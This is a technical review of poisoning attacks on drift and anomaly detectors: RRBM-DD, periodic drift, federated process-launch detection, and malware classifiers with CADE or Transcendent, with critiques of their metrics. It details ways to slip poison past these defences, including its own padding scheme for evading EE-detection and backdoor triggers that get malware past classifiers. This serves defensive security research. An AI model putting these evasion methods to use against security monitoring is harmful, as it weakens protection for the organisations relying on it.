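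Both safeguards mainly protect what the network learns and help less with interpreting a batch full of unfamiliar points. Such a batch should produce a large reconstruction error whether the points come from an attacker or from a real change. The gates could also treat the start of a real change as noise.

### Relative Loss of Robustness

To compare drift detectors under attack, Korycki and Krawczyk propose a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness (RLR). If M₀ is the classifier's performance on the clean stream and Mₗ its performance at poison level l, then

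RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ) / M₀.

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% has an RLR of 0.2. To combine several poison levels, the formula multiplies each RLRₗ by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of levels. The weights sum to 1.

The reported scores can't have come from this formula. RLR measures a loss, so lower values should be better, but Korycki and Krawczyk rank the detector with the highest value first. With five levels and equal weights, the formula also divides by five twice, so the combined score can't exceed 0.2 for any loss of up to 100%, yet the reported scores go up to 0.95. Korycki and Krawczyk (2023) kept the formula when they published the work under the same title in the journal *Machine Learning*.

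The scores presumably give the share of clean performance that remains, averaged over the five levels, so 0.95 would mean a 5% loss. This interpretation fits the ranking and the description of the results, but it implies something strange about one of the streams.

Even if calculated correctly, the measure would be of little use for judging how much accuracy is given up for robustness, because it compares each detector only with its own performance on clean data. A detector that is equally poor with and without an attack could therefore score highly. Suppose one detector has an accuracy of 90% on clean data and 72% under attack, while another has 60% and 57%. The second retains 95% of its performance and the first only 80%, but an operator would be better off with the first in both situations.

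### Results on twelve streams

Korycki and Krawczyk compared RRBM-DD with five standard drift detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million points each. They generated six streams with sudden, gradual or incremental drift using MOA, a software package for simulating data streams. The other six held real data from physics, protein research, office sensors, an attack by hijacked household devices, and the KDD network-intrusion collection. They paired every detector with the same classifier, a decision tree that learns from each point as it arrives, and tuned each detector automatically for each stream.

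For the instance-based attack, they flipped the labels of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the points, chosen at random. For the concept-based attack, they injected 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial concepts of 250 points each. They first ran the tests with every point labelled, then with only 5% to 30% labelled. They repeated each sparsely labelled test ten times, with a different random choice of labelled points each time.

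Each classifier predicted every point before training on it, and its accuracy was measured from those predictions. When few labels were flipped, accuracy was acceptable with every detector. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of classifiers with standard detectors often fell close to that of random guessing, while the classifier with RRBM-DD showed no sharp decline even at 25%. In the concept-based attack, every classifier with a standard detector eventually did worse than random guessing.

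The table gives the reported robustness scores, averaged over the 12 streams, for RRBM-DD and for the rivals with the best and worst average ranks. Higher scores are better.

| Attack and labelling | EDDM (worst rival) | WSTD (best rival) | RRBM-DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, all points labelled | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Flipped labels, 5–30% labelled | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Injected concepts, all points labelled | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
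| Injected concepts, 5–30% labelled | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

RRBM-DD had the highest score on every stream in all four settings. Its lead was larger against injected concepts than against flipped labels. On the KDD intrusion stream with full labelling, it scored 0.83 against flipped labels, while the best rival scored 0.69. Against injected concepts, the scores were 0.76 and 0.47.

Korycki and Krawczyk also removed the safeguards one at a time. The next table gives the average scores over the same streams, combining the fully and sparsely labelled tests.

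| Version of the detector | Flipped labels | Injected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Modified energy function only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Without its safeguards, the network did about as well as the best standard detectors, so most of the advantage comes from the safeguards. The robust gradient helped more against flipped labels, and the energy function more against injected concepts. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that the gradient dampens individual extreme points, while the noise model can represent a whole group of poison points.

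The pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the safeguards help, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. The largest concept-based attack added 25,000 poison points, which is 2.5% of a stream of 1 million points and less than 0.3% of the protein stream's 9.6 million. EDDM scored 0.18 on the protein stream. If that score is the share of accuracy that remained, the average attack, which injected 52 concepts, eliminated 82% of the classifier's correct predictions. Each group of 250 poison points would then have eliminated as many correct predictions as if the classifier had failed completely for about 150,000 points, even though it was receiving correct labels again as soon as the group had passed. Either the scores measure something else, perhaps accuracy near the attacks, or something went wrong in the experiment.

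Two smaller details also need explaining. Korycki and Krawczyk give RDDM a worse average rank than FHDDM in the fully labelled concept-based test, even though RDDM scored higher on ten of the 12 streams. They also made the injected concepts with MOA's generators, which suits the simulated streams, but they do not describe what a generated concept looked like in a stream of real protein data.

The poison was also milder in design than the threat they describe. They insist that adversarial drift differs from noise because an attacker crafts his points to do damage, but they made their poison by flipping the labels of random points, which is a standard way to simulate noise. They did not test an attacker who knows about the Boltzmann machine and targets its weaknesses. Attackers can target a drift detector directly, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) investigate this problem for malware in *Empirical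 Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

### The response to real drift

A detector that never signals drift would ignore all false drift, so it matters how quickly RRBM-DD still responds to real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk did not measure this. They report no detection delay, missed-drift count or false-alarm rate, and their tables do not give accuracy on clean streams. They infer that the detector remains sensitive to real drift from the classifier's high accuracy under attack. This evidence is indirect, particularly because the classifier was an adaptive tree, which can adjust to drift to some extent without an external detector.

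The detector will probably be somewhat slow to accept real drift, because an injected concept can at first look exactly like a sudden real drift. Unless the poison points have some other distinguishing feature, the detector can only tell the two apart by waiting to see whether the change lasts. To ignore injected concepts of 250 points, it would have to wait for more than 250 points before accepting a real change.

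Waiting causes more errors when fewer points have labels. Suppose the detector waits for 300 labelled points, and the old classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% when a real drift occurs. If every point is labelled, the delay causes about 135 extra errors, and ten such drifts in a stream of 1 million points reduce overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If only 5% of the points have labels, 300 labelled points take 6,000 points to arrive. Each drift then causes about 2,700 extra errors, and ten of them reduce accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. An attacker can also cause more errors by injecting longer concepts, which force the operator to choose a longer wait.

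### Are attacks small and periodic?

Korycki and Krawczyk separate attacks from real drift by assuming that real drift becomes increasingly present as the stream continues, while attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data. Their concept-based experiments satisfy this assumption by design because each injected concept ended after 250 points, a length they did not vary.

Attacks can be small, as Bhargava's attack on the one-class support vector machine was, but that attack did not require the poison points to come and go. The boiling-frog attack on network detectors contradicts the assumption more directly, because its poison grows every week and never stops, which is how real drift is supposed to behave. An attacker who knows that the detector ignores brief changes has a reason to make the poisoning last.

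Legitimate changes can also be brief and periodic. Customers shop differently before Christmas and return to their usual habits in January. If a detector treats this seasonal change as an attack, the classifier will be inaccurate every December, when fraud is presumably also common.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, describe a case from water networks, where engineers use drift in pressure readings to find leaks. Water demand follows daily and weekly cycles. When the drift detector compared day-long windows, it flagged weekends. With week-long windows, it mainly flagged the leak, because every window contained a full weekly cycle.

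The same property can hide an attack. If a drift detector compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and an attacker sends poison every Monday, each window contains exactly one Monday. The two windows then have the same share of poison, so the detector finds no difference. Hinder and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a detector that compares two adjacent windows of equal length misses every drift that repeats with a period of that length.

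They confirmed this in 500 simulated runs for each set-up, with streams of 1,000 points and windows of 100. Small p-values indicate drift, but with adjacent sliding windows even the smallest p-value in a stream was typically between 0.27 and 0.39, which is not good evidence of drift. Detectors with a growing reference window or a fixed reference of 150 points easily found the same periodic drift, but one with a fixed reference of 100 points missed it.

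To exploit this, the attacker has to know or guess the length of the window, and his poison must already be in the data when monitoring begins. If he starts later, the first poisoned Monday enters the newer window while the older one is still clean, and the detector may detect the change. Hinder and colleagues also warn that such attacks may be numerically unstable. The proof does not directly cover RRBM-DD, which follows a trend instead of comparing two fixed windows. But it does show that periodic change is no easier to detect than other change, and that it cannot be detected at all with a badly chosen window.

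### Drift signals with and without poison

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) counted how often EDDM, a standard drift detector, signals drift when a stream contains poison. They trained five stream classifiers on IoTID20, a dataset of normal and malicious traffic from household devices, and used EDDM to monitor the classifiers' output. They poisoned the training points by either flipping their labels or adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. They did not test RRBM-DD, so the experiment does not check Korycki and Krawczyk's results.

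Adding up the reported counts for the five classifiers without a defence gives the following totals.

| Type of poison | Signals at a poison share of 0% | Signals at 40% | Signals at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 41 | 49 | 47 |
| Noise in the features | 52 | 38 | 30 |

If an operator had used EDDM's signals as a poisoning alarm, clean data would have triggered about as many alarms as an attack. With noise in the features, EDDM signaled less often as the share of poisoned data rose. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that a drift signal is not proof of poisoning.

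The counts are too unstable to support much more than that. At a poison share of 0%, both rows describe clean data and should be nearly equal. But with the Streaming Random Patches classifier, EDDM signalled drift twice in one test and 13 times in the other. Nwokoye and colleagues ran no repeated trials or significance tests, which they leave to future work.

Three of the five classifiers had also learned very little. In the label-flip test, their accuracy on clean data was 0.942 and their precision was 0.888. A classifier would get the same scores by putting every record in the larger class, if that class made up 94.2% of the data. EDDM may therefore have been responding to the order in which the rarer class appeared in the stream.

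Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether the signals fell on poisoned points. None did in the tests with flipped labels, and at most one per test did in the tests with noise. In one test with a 40% poison share, only one of 24 signals fell on a poisoned point. This overlap is implausibly low, because about ten of the 24 would have hit a poisoned point by chance. When every label was flipped, any signal in the training data would have had to hit one. The comparison probably matched positions in two different parts of the data, so the low overlap is not strong evidence that the signals were unrelated to the poison.

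The experiment also tested a defence called adversarial training, which adds an attacked copy of each training batch. When used against flipped labels, the defence reduced the accuracy of Streaming Random Patches on clean data from 0.936 to 0.112, and that of Leveraging Bagging, which combines several trees, from 0.898 to 0.429. With two classes, the copy repeats every record with the opposite label, so the classifier is trained on contradictory labels. When the attacker had flipped every label, Streaming Random Patches reached 0.906 with the defence, possibly because flipping the labels again restored the correct ones.

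The defence did much less harm when used against noise in the features. On clean data, the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging rose from 0.894 to 0.948, while the accuracy of a single Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, fell from 0.942 to 0.686. A classifier can still learn something useful from slightly altered copies with correct labels.

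## Detectors trained jointly on many computers

Drift detectors compare new data with old. When many computers train one detector together, the operator can also compare the computers with one another. A software update that reaches most of them changes their data in much the same way, so no single computer stands out. But an attacker who controls a few computers changes only the data from those few. This comparison might separate attacks from ordinary drift, though an uncompromised computer that differs from the rest could be mistaken for one the attacker controls.

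The security company F-Secure tested the idea for SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI and big data. In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) poisoned a jointly trained anomaly detector. In *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020) then tried to defend the detector.

### Scoring one program that starts another

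A running program, called a process, often starts other processes. Microsoft Word starts many processes, and many processes start the Windows command line, but Word rarely starts the command line. When it does, the cause is often a malicious document. F-Secure's detector, Process Launch Distribution (PLD), looks for pairs like this, in which the parent and child processes are both common but rarely occur together.

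Leaving out a few small constants, the score of a pair is

score(A, B) = P(A starts B) / (P(A is the parent) × P(B is the child)),

where each probability is a share of all recorded launches. A low score is suspicious. Suppose a company's computers record 1,000,000 launches in a day, with Word as the parent in 20,000 and the command line as the child in 10,000. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command line about 200 times. It did so twice, so the score is 2/200, or 0.01.

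The detector sorts launches into ten categories by score. Category 1 holds the 90% with the highest scores, category 2 the next 9%, category 3 the next 0.9%, and so on. A launch in category 6 is among the lowest-scoring 0.001%.

Each computer, or client, counts its own launches and regularly sends the counts to a central server. The server adds up the clients' counts for each pair, calculates the scores and thresholds, and sends the shared model back to every client.

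One hostile client can shift this model because nothing limits the counts a client can report, and the honest counts for a rare pair are tiny. If an attacker's computer reports 500 extra launches of the command line by Word, the score in the example rises from 0.01 to 2.3, although the total grows by only 0.05%. Such a large report would not necessarily look odd, because clients' counts can vary widely. The 247 clients in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment averaged 91,007 launches a day, but one reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total.

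### Three ways to hide a launch

The attacker wants to start one particular program from another on a victim's computer without being flagged, so this is targeted poisoning. He knows the current shared model but not what the other clients will report next. Kirichenko and colleagues tried three attacks, each with a single client and a single update:

1. In the *count-raising attack*, he reports extra launches of the target pair. This worked about half the time with the number he calculated from the current model, and every time when he added 20% to it.
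2. In the *negative-count attack*, he reports negative launches of the parent and the child, which makes the pair look less rare by comparison. This reached category 1 in 70% of attempts, but a server can stop it by refusing negative numbers.
3. In the *threshold-lowering attack*, he leaves the target pair alone and reports many other rare pairs. They fill the bottom of the distribution, so the thresholds fall below the target's score. With 9,047 launches, he moved one pair from category 6 to category 4, and with 345,466 he moved another from 5 to 2.

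The 9,047 launches were only 0.04% of all launches in the model, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that ordinary concept drift could explain the resulting change. The larger attack added 1.5% and shifted the thresholds enough that an automated alarm on the shared model should detect it. A drift detector would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching only the larger attack.

The server could instead compare each client's contributions with its own earlier ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this often reveals the poisoning, but not when the attacker needs only a few hundred launches. It also fails if the client was hostile from the start. Marchal and colleagues thought keeping a history for every client would take too many resources, so they turned to methods that use only the latest contributions.

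### Combining the counts more cautiously

One group of defences, called robust aggregation, keeps every client but limits each one's influence. Marchal and colleagues tested three versions. The first takes the median of the clients' counts for each pair instead of their sum. The second, the trimmed mean, drops the largest 10%, 30% or 50% of the counts. The third, weight normalisation, converts each client's counts into shares, so that all clients have equal weight, and then trims the top 10%.

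These methods have trouble with rare pairs. Most pairs in the main experiment appeared in the records of fewer than ten of the 3,149 clients. Suppose three honest clients report 5, 8 and 11 launches of a pair. If one hostile client reports 10,000, the median of the four counts is 9.5 and the attack fails. If five hostile clients each report 10,000, the median is 10,000. The attacker needs a majority only among the clients that report the pair. Since an attacker poisons an anomaly detector to hide something rare, he will usually need only a few hostile clients.

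### EE-detection

Marchal and colleagues' own method, EE-detection, examines each contribution before the server adds it to the total. Both of the attacks that remain once the server refuses negative numbers add launches of rare pairs, so the method measures how much of a client's activity is rare. For each category from 2 to 10, it calculates two features:

- the share of the client's launches that fall into the category
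- the share that comes from the most frequent single pair in the category.

That makes 18 features. Suppose an honest client reports 90,000 launches, including nine in category 6, of which at most four come from the same pair. Its two features for category 6 are 0.0001 and about 0.00004. If an attacker adds 1,630 launches of one category 6 pair, a number Marchal and colleagues used in one test, both features rise to about 0.018.

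"EE" stands for elliptic envelope, a method that fits a multivariate normal distribution to past contributions presumed to be honest. It then measures how far a new contribution x lies from their mean μ, using

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. A given difference counts for more in a feature that hardly varies among honest clients. The server rejects a contribution if the distance exceeds a threshold, and a setting called contamination determines how strict this is. At 0.05, the threshold leaves about 5% of the training contributions outside, and at 0.001 about 0.1%.

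The server discards a rejected contribution completely and adds up the others as usual. It does not ban the client, and it tests the client's next contribution afresh.

To measure the detection rate, Marchal and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 contributions in each of ten tests, which combined five target pairs with the two remaining attacks. EE-detection caught all 1,000 in every test. When they split the count-raising attack evenly among 50 clients, EE-detection missed one of the 250 poisoned contributions across the five pairs.

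They compared it with AUROR, an older method that also rejects whole contributions. AUROR splits the clients into two clusters on each feature and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. In this comparison, it used the same 18 features and rejected any client that was in the smaller cluster at least four times. In the test with 50 hostile clients, AUROR missed 136 of the 250 poisoned contributions.

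The next table covers the count-raising attack. A robust aggregation method "protected" a pair if the pair stayed in category 4 or higher. The last column shows how far, on average, the method moved pairs from their usual categories when there was no attack.

| Defence | One hostile client | Five hostile clients | Average change without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Protected 5 of 5 pairs | Protected 1 of 5 | 0.92 |
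| Trimmed mean, 50% | Protected 5 of 5 | Protected 1 of 5 | 1.13 |
| Trimmed mean, 30% | Protected 3 of 5 | Protected 0 of 5 | 0.96 |
| Weight normalisation | Protected 0 of 5 | Protected 0 of 5 | 0.75 |
| AUROR | Caught 875–1,000 of 1,000 contributions | Caught 20 of 25 | 0.26 |
| EE-detection | Caught 1,000 of 1,000 | Caught 25 of 25 | 0.14 |

None of the robust aggregation methods fully stopped the threshold-lowering attack, even with only one hostile client. They also changed the shared model a great deal when nobody was attacking. The median and the 50% trimmed mean moved some pairs by as many as five categories, which could make a highly suspicious launch look ordinary.

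### Does EE-detection escape the trade-off?

Marchal and colleagues conclude that EE-detection was best both at stopping attacks and at keeping the shared model useful. The table supports this, and the defences that changed the model most did not protect it best. Both findings are evidence against the idea that better protection must mean a greater loss of accuracy.

The evidence on accuracy is indirect, however. Marchal and colleagues measured how far the categories moved from those of the undefended model, which they took to be the best available, and did not count missed intrusions or false positives. An average change of 0.14 means that at most 14% of the pairs compared changed category. But the comparison left out pairs that were in category 3 or higher both with and without the defence, and these rare pairs are the ones the detector is meant to find.

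The results also come from two different contamination settings. For the count-raising attack, EE-detection used 0.05 and discarded 241 of the 3,149 contributions (7.7%) when there was no attack. (AUROR discarded 568, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% that Marchal and colleagues report for it on a larger set.) For the threshold-lowering attack, EE-detection used 0.001 and rejected only about 0.1% of honest contributions. Marchal and colleagues do not report how well EE-detection caught the count-raising attack at this more lenient setting in the large experiment.

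In an earlier, smaller test, Marchal and colleagues applied nine attacks to 500 honest contributions. At 0.001, EE-detection caught 4,477 of the 4,500 poisoned versions and rejected one of the 500 honest ones. At 0.01, it caught all 4,500 and rejected three, so the trade-off was mild on these data. The 23 misses could still matter, because a single poisoned contribution that passes can do all the damage. Marchal and colleagues themselves argue that a detection rate below 100% is inadequate if the attacker can choose which client to poison.

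The attackers in these experiments also did not try to evade EE-detection. All 18 features are shares of a client's own launches, and none measures how many launches it reported. An attacker with 50 clients could multiply each client's honest counts by 36, bringing its total to about 3.3 million launches, and then add 33 launches of the target pair to each client. The honest shares would stay the same, and the fake launches would make up 0.00001 of each client's total, which is typical of honest clients in category 6. The attacker might need somewhat more fake launches, since the padding also changes the shared counts. A cap on how many launches a client can contribute would make this attack harder, but the honest client with 5.6 million launches would exceed any cap low enough to stop it.

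### Three months on 40,000 computers

Marchal and colleagues then ran EE-detection for three months on an experimental system that received over 40,000 contributions a day. They trained it once, on a week of contributions from June 2020, and used it from July to October with contamination set to 0.001. The server rebuilt the shared model every day. EE-detection rejected between 0.05% and 0.2% of the contributions each day. The rate showed no trend, although it fluctuated more during the summer holidays.

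*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), F-Secure's summary of the work, describes the method as seemingly "immune" to concept drift. One likely reason is that the categories come from the current shared model. When a new program spreads to most computers, its launches no longer count as rare in that model, so a typical client's features hardly change. A patient attacker could exploit this by moving his target pair into a slightly more common category one day, so that EE-detection applies that category's looser standard to it the next.

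The trial contained no known attacks, so it shows only that the number of rejections stayed low. A method that had gradually lost its ability to detect poison could have produced the same result. To test for this, Marchal and colleagues would have had to poison some of the later contributions.

The trial also suggests that EE-detection would make a poor alarm for poisoning. EE-detection rejected about 40 contributions a day (range 20 to 80), so an alarm triggered by every rejection would have sounded every day. If five hostile clients had joined, the daily count would have stayed well within that range.

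### Honest clients with unusual computers

Most of the rejected contributions came from clients that were rejected only once. A few dozen clients were rejected on 10 to 45 of the 93 days, and Marchal and colleagues examined 20 of them:

- five were servers running repeated maintenance tasks
- four ran rare but harmless software that launches many processes
- three had only just installed the detector
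- three were installing, updating or repairing software
- two were undergoing penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses
- one had a user doing unusual work such as malware analysis
- one was malfunctioning
- one showed nothing abnormal.

Discarding the data from the penetration tests, the malware analysis and the malfunction probably improved the shared model, since a detector shouldn't learn to accept such launches. The other 16 clients were behaving legitimately, but Marchal and colleagues argue that leaving out their rare habits may also be useful, because attackers have fewer harmless-looking launches to imitate when the model is stricter.

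The loss of accuracy falls on those 16 clients. If the server keeps discarding a maintenance server's contributions, the shared model never learns that its routine launches are normal there, and the detector may keep flagging them. An overall rejection rate of 0.1% can hide a rate of almost 50% for one client. Few clients are affected, but an organisation's servers are often the computers it most wants to protect.

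Marchal and colleagues suggest exempting known launches or training a separate shared model for servers. *FedMon* (2025), a system that monitors groups of cloud computers, has a related design. The groups jointly train an autoencoder on normal behaviour, and each adds a detector fitted to its own patterns. This should reduce false positives on unusual computers. However, a separate model for servers has fewer contributors, so each hostile contributor has more influence.

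### Limiting influence instead of rejecting clients

Later systems often train neural networks jointly, which is called federated learning. Each client trains the network on its own data and sends the resulting changes to the network's weights, called an update, to the server, which averages the updates. As with the launch counts, an attacker can gain influence by sending very large numbers.

In *Entente*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used federated learning to train an anomaly detector that looks for unusual connections in network logs. Their clients differed greatly in size and structure, so they limited the size of each client's update instead of rejecting unusual updates. With this limit, an attacker who added malicious connections to the training data and enlarged his updates succeeded less than 10% of the time in one of the main settings. On one of the three datasets, the jointly trained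 detector was more precise than one trained on all the data in one place.

In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) directly measured how defences treat unusual clients. They trained a classifier to recognise normal traffic and 14 types of attack on industrial devices, using a public dataset divided among ten simulated sites. The classifier learns from labels, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector, but the server faces the same problem. Joint training raised the average F1 score from 0.536 for sites training alone to 0.706, mostly because it gave sites information about attacks that were rare in their own data.

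In their method, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to produce a reference update. It accepts a site's update if it is at most κ times as long as the reference and its direction is not too different. They compared this with multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another. The table gives the results without an attack. "Typical" sites are the third whose mix of traffic was most like the clean dataset, and "unusual" sites are the third whose mix was least like it.

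| Rule | Typical sites accepted | Unusual sites accepted | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |
| Length limit κ = 1.5 | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
| Length limit κ = 2.5 | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| Length limit κ = 3.5 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |

Strict rules mainly excluded the unusual sites, which often held rare types of attack that the others needed to learn. The loosest rule in the table treated both groups alike and lost no accuracy compared with plain averaging. It also still protected against a crude attack. When two of the ten sites sent enlarged updates in the opposite direction, the F1 score was 0.696 with κ at 3.5 and 0.683 with κ at 1.5, while plain averaging fell to 0.091. Aljumaily and colleagues chose κ partly using their test data, so other operators may find it harder to choose such a good value.

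The loose rule failed against a targeted attack. Two sites trained the classifier to label attack traffic as normal whenever it carried a certain marker. Their updates were small and pointed in roughly the same direction as the reference, so the server accepted them, and the attack succeeded on nearly 100% of the marked traffic. A trimmed mean cut this to about 5%, but lowered the F1 score on clean data from 0.708 to 0.690. The trimmed mean worked better here than in F-Secure's experiments, probably because every site sends a value for every weight, whereas only a few computers report a rare process pair. Aljumaily and colleagues also added noise and stricter limits to their own method, which reduced the attack's success to 15% with an F1 score of 0.680, or to 9% with a score of 0.615.

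## Malware classifiers paired with a drift detector

An antivirus company's analysts have time to examine only a small share of the files it receives, so the company may pair its malware classifier with a drift detector that chooses which files they see. The classifier learns from files labelled as malware or harmless, so it isn't strictly an anomaly detector. The drift detector is closer to one because it flags files that don't fit its training data. An attacker can poison the drift detector as well as the classifier.

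### How the two models work together

In a typical arrangement, the operator repeats four steps every month:

1. The classifier labels each new file as malware or harmless.
2. The drift detector scores how badly each file fits the training data and ranks the files by that score.
3. Analysts check the k files at the top of the ranking, correct their labels and block any malware.
4. The operator adds the checked files to the training set and retrains both models.

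This kind of drift detector assesses one file at a time, whereas DDM and similar methods signal a change in the stream as a whole.

Malware changes fast enough to justify pairing a classifier with a drift detector. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a classifier that they never updated missed 38% of malware on average. When analysts labelled 200 apps a month, the best earlier method of choosing those apps reduced this to 14%, and their own method reduced it to 9%. Their method also had a false positive rate of 0.48%, compared with 0.86% for the earlier one.

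To get a malicious program through, an attacker now needs the classifier to label it harmless and the drift detector to leave it out of the top k. If he also wants to poison the next training set, his poison files must look unusual enough for the drift detector to select them.

### CADE: distance from the centre of a class

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) builds a drift detector from an autoencoder and uses each file's compressed form as its coordinates in a new space. Training minimises both the usual reconstruction error and a contrastive loss, which is large when two files of the same class lie far apart or two files of different classes lie close together. After training, each class should form a tight group.

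CADE then measures how far the training files of each class lie from the centre of their group. If d̃ is the median of those distances, a new file at distance d from the centre gets the score

A = |d − d̃| / (b × m),

where m is the median absolute deviation of the training files' distances from d̃, and b is a constant, commonly 1.48. CADE calculates this score for every class, keeps the smallest, and treats the file as drifting if it exceeds 3.5.

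If d̃ is 3 and m is 1 for harmless files, a new file 9 units from their centre scores 6/1.48, or 4.1. CADE flags the file if it is also far from the malware centre. If it is close to the malware centre, CADE does not flag it, even when the classifier has labelled it harmless. The score does not depend on the classifier's label, so the two models can disagree about a file without anyone checking it.

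Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families. They left one family at a time out of the training data and used CADE to find its members among the test files. The average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for an older drift detector called Transcend. In another test, a classifier scored 0.70 on a newer set of apps. Adding 150 labelled apps that CADE had selected raised the score to 0.92.

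But the family test contained no harmless apps, which make up about 94% of the large AndroZoo collection. Chen and colleagues found that with such a majority, CADE struggled to recognise new malware families because its autoencoder often placed them among the harmless apps. Yang, Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training set contained no poison, and left attacks on CADE to future work.

### Transcendent: comparing a file with others of its class

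*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Transcendent, an improved version of Transcend. Transcendent calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of a class's training files that fit the class at least as badly as a new file does. One common measure of fit is the distance from the boundary that a support vector machine draws between the two classes.

Suppose ten harmless training files lie 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units from the boundary, on the harmless side, and a new file lies 3 units from it on the same side. Three of the ten are at least as close to the boundary, so the new file's p-value for the harmless class, called its *credibility*, is 0.3. Only one of ten malware training files lies at least as far onto the harmless side as the new file, at 4 units, so the p-value for the malware class is 0.1. The new file's *confidence* is 1 minus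 that, or 0.9. Multiplying credibility by confidence gives 0.27, and the files with the lowest products go to the analysts.

A file 50 units from the boundary on the harmless side would get the best possible score, 1, although no training file lies near it. CADE would probably flag the same file because it is far from both centres.

Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without a drift detector, it became worse than random guessing in under a year. Two versions of the drift detector Transcendent set aside the apps with low credibility and kept the F1 score on the remaining apps above 0.8 for two years.

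For the same two versions, they conclude that the classifier would have misclassified every file they set aside, because its F1 score on those files was 0. But F1 doesn't count harmless files that a classifier correctly labels harmless, so a score of 0 means only that the classifier would have caught none of the malware in the group. The group could still include many harmless files that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and an analyst would have to review each of them unnecessarily.

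### Poisoning both models

Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a classifier paired with the drift detector CADE or Transcendent. Their training sets were 4,741 malicious and 17,565 harmless Windows programs from Bodmas, and 4,542 malicious and 40,947 harmless Android apps from Androzoo. For each dataset, they used the files from a single later month to set how unusual a file had to be to reach the analysts. In most experiments, k was 500.

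The attacker can't submit false labels, because the operator does a rough check of every file before adding it to the training set. Instead, he adds a fixed pattern of features, called a trigger, to harmless programs, which keep their correct label. The retrained classifier may learn to associate the trigger with harmless files, a hidden weakness called a backdoor, which he later exploits by adding the trigger to malware. He prepares the attack on substitutes for the operator's models, which he trains on the tenth of the original training files that he knows. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

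Against the classifier alone, adding poison helped the attacker or made almost no difference. In the least successful version of the attack on Bodmas, the share of malware that passed as harmless rose from 87.1% with 100 poison files to 91.3% with 1,000. On Androzoo, it was above 99% with every amount of poison. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai had earlier attacked a malware classifier without a drift detector. Their attack also grew stronger with more poison, reducing the detection rate for malware with their trigger from 99.23% to as low as 0%.

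When the malware also had to get past the drift detector, more poison could make the attack less successful. This happened with CADE on both datasets, and with Transcendent when it was built on the same kind of autoencoder as CADE. Yang, Lie and Papernot lowered k to 200 for the Androzoo test of Transcendent because the effect was clearer at that value, so the effect probably depends partly on how many files the analysts check.

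They attribute the decline to the reconstruction loss. To reconstruct the poison files, the autoencoder can't give them all nearly the same coordinates. There is little room around the centre of the harmless class, so as poison files accumulate, the network learns to place files with the trigger farther out. Malware with the trigger then also lands far from the centre, where CADE is more likely to flag it. If they are right, the effect should be greatest when the autoencoder has few coordinates to work with.

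The reported distances only partly support this. The table shows how far malware with the trigger lay from the centre of the harmless files, first with the least poison and then with the most (100 and 1,000 files on Bodmas, 500 and 4,000 on Androzoo). The small autoencoder has 8 coordinates and the large one has 128. The columns show which substitute the attacker used to prepare the trigger.

| Operator's autoencoder | Substitute classifier | Large substitute autoencoder | Small substitute autoencoder |
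|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas, small | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| Bodmas, large | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Androzoo, small | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| Androzoo, large | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The distance grew in seven of the twelve cases and shrank in five. On Bodmas, it grew only with the small autoencoder, as expected if limited capacity is the cause. On Androzoo, it grew more with the large one, which is hard to explain by limited capacity. The explanation is plausible, but another factor also seems to be involved.

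The finding is also only partly reassuring for a defender, because an attacker who learns that extra poison hurts him can use less, or perhaps none. On Bodmas, the strongest trigger got 95.6% to 100% of malware past an unpoisoned classifier, and 91.3% to 100% past one trained on 1,000 poison files. Poisoning helped more with weak triggers. With the weakest one on Androzoo, it raised the share of malware that got past the classifier from about 72% to about 87%. Poisoning therefore contributed little to the attack on the classifier at the strongest settings, which are the ones used to study the amount of poison.

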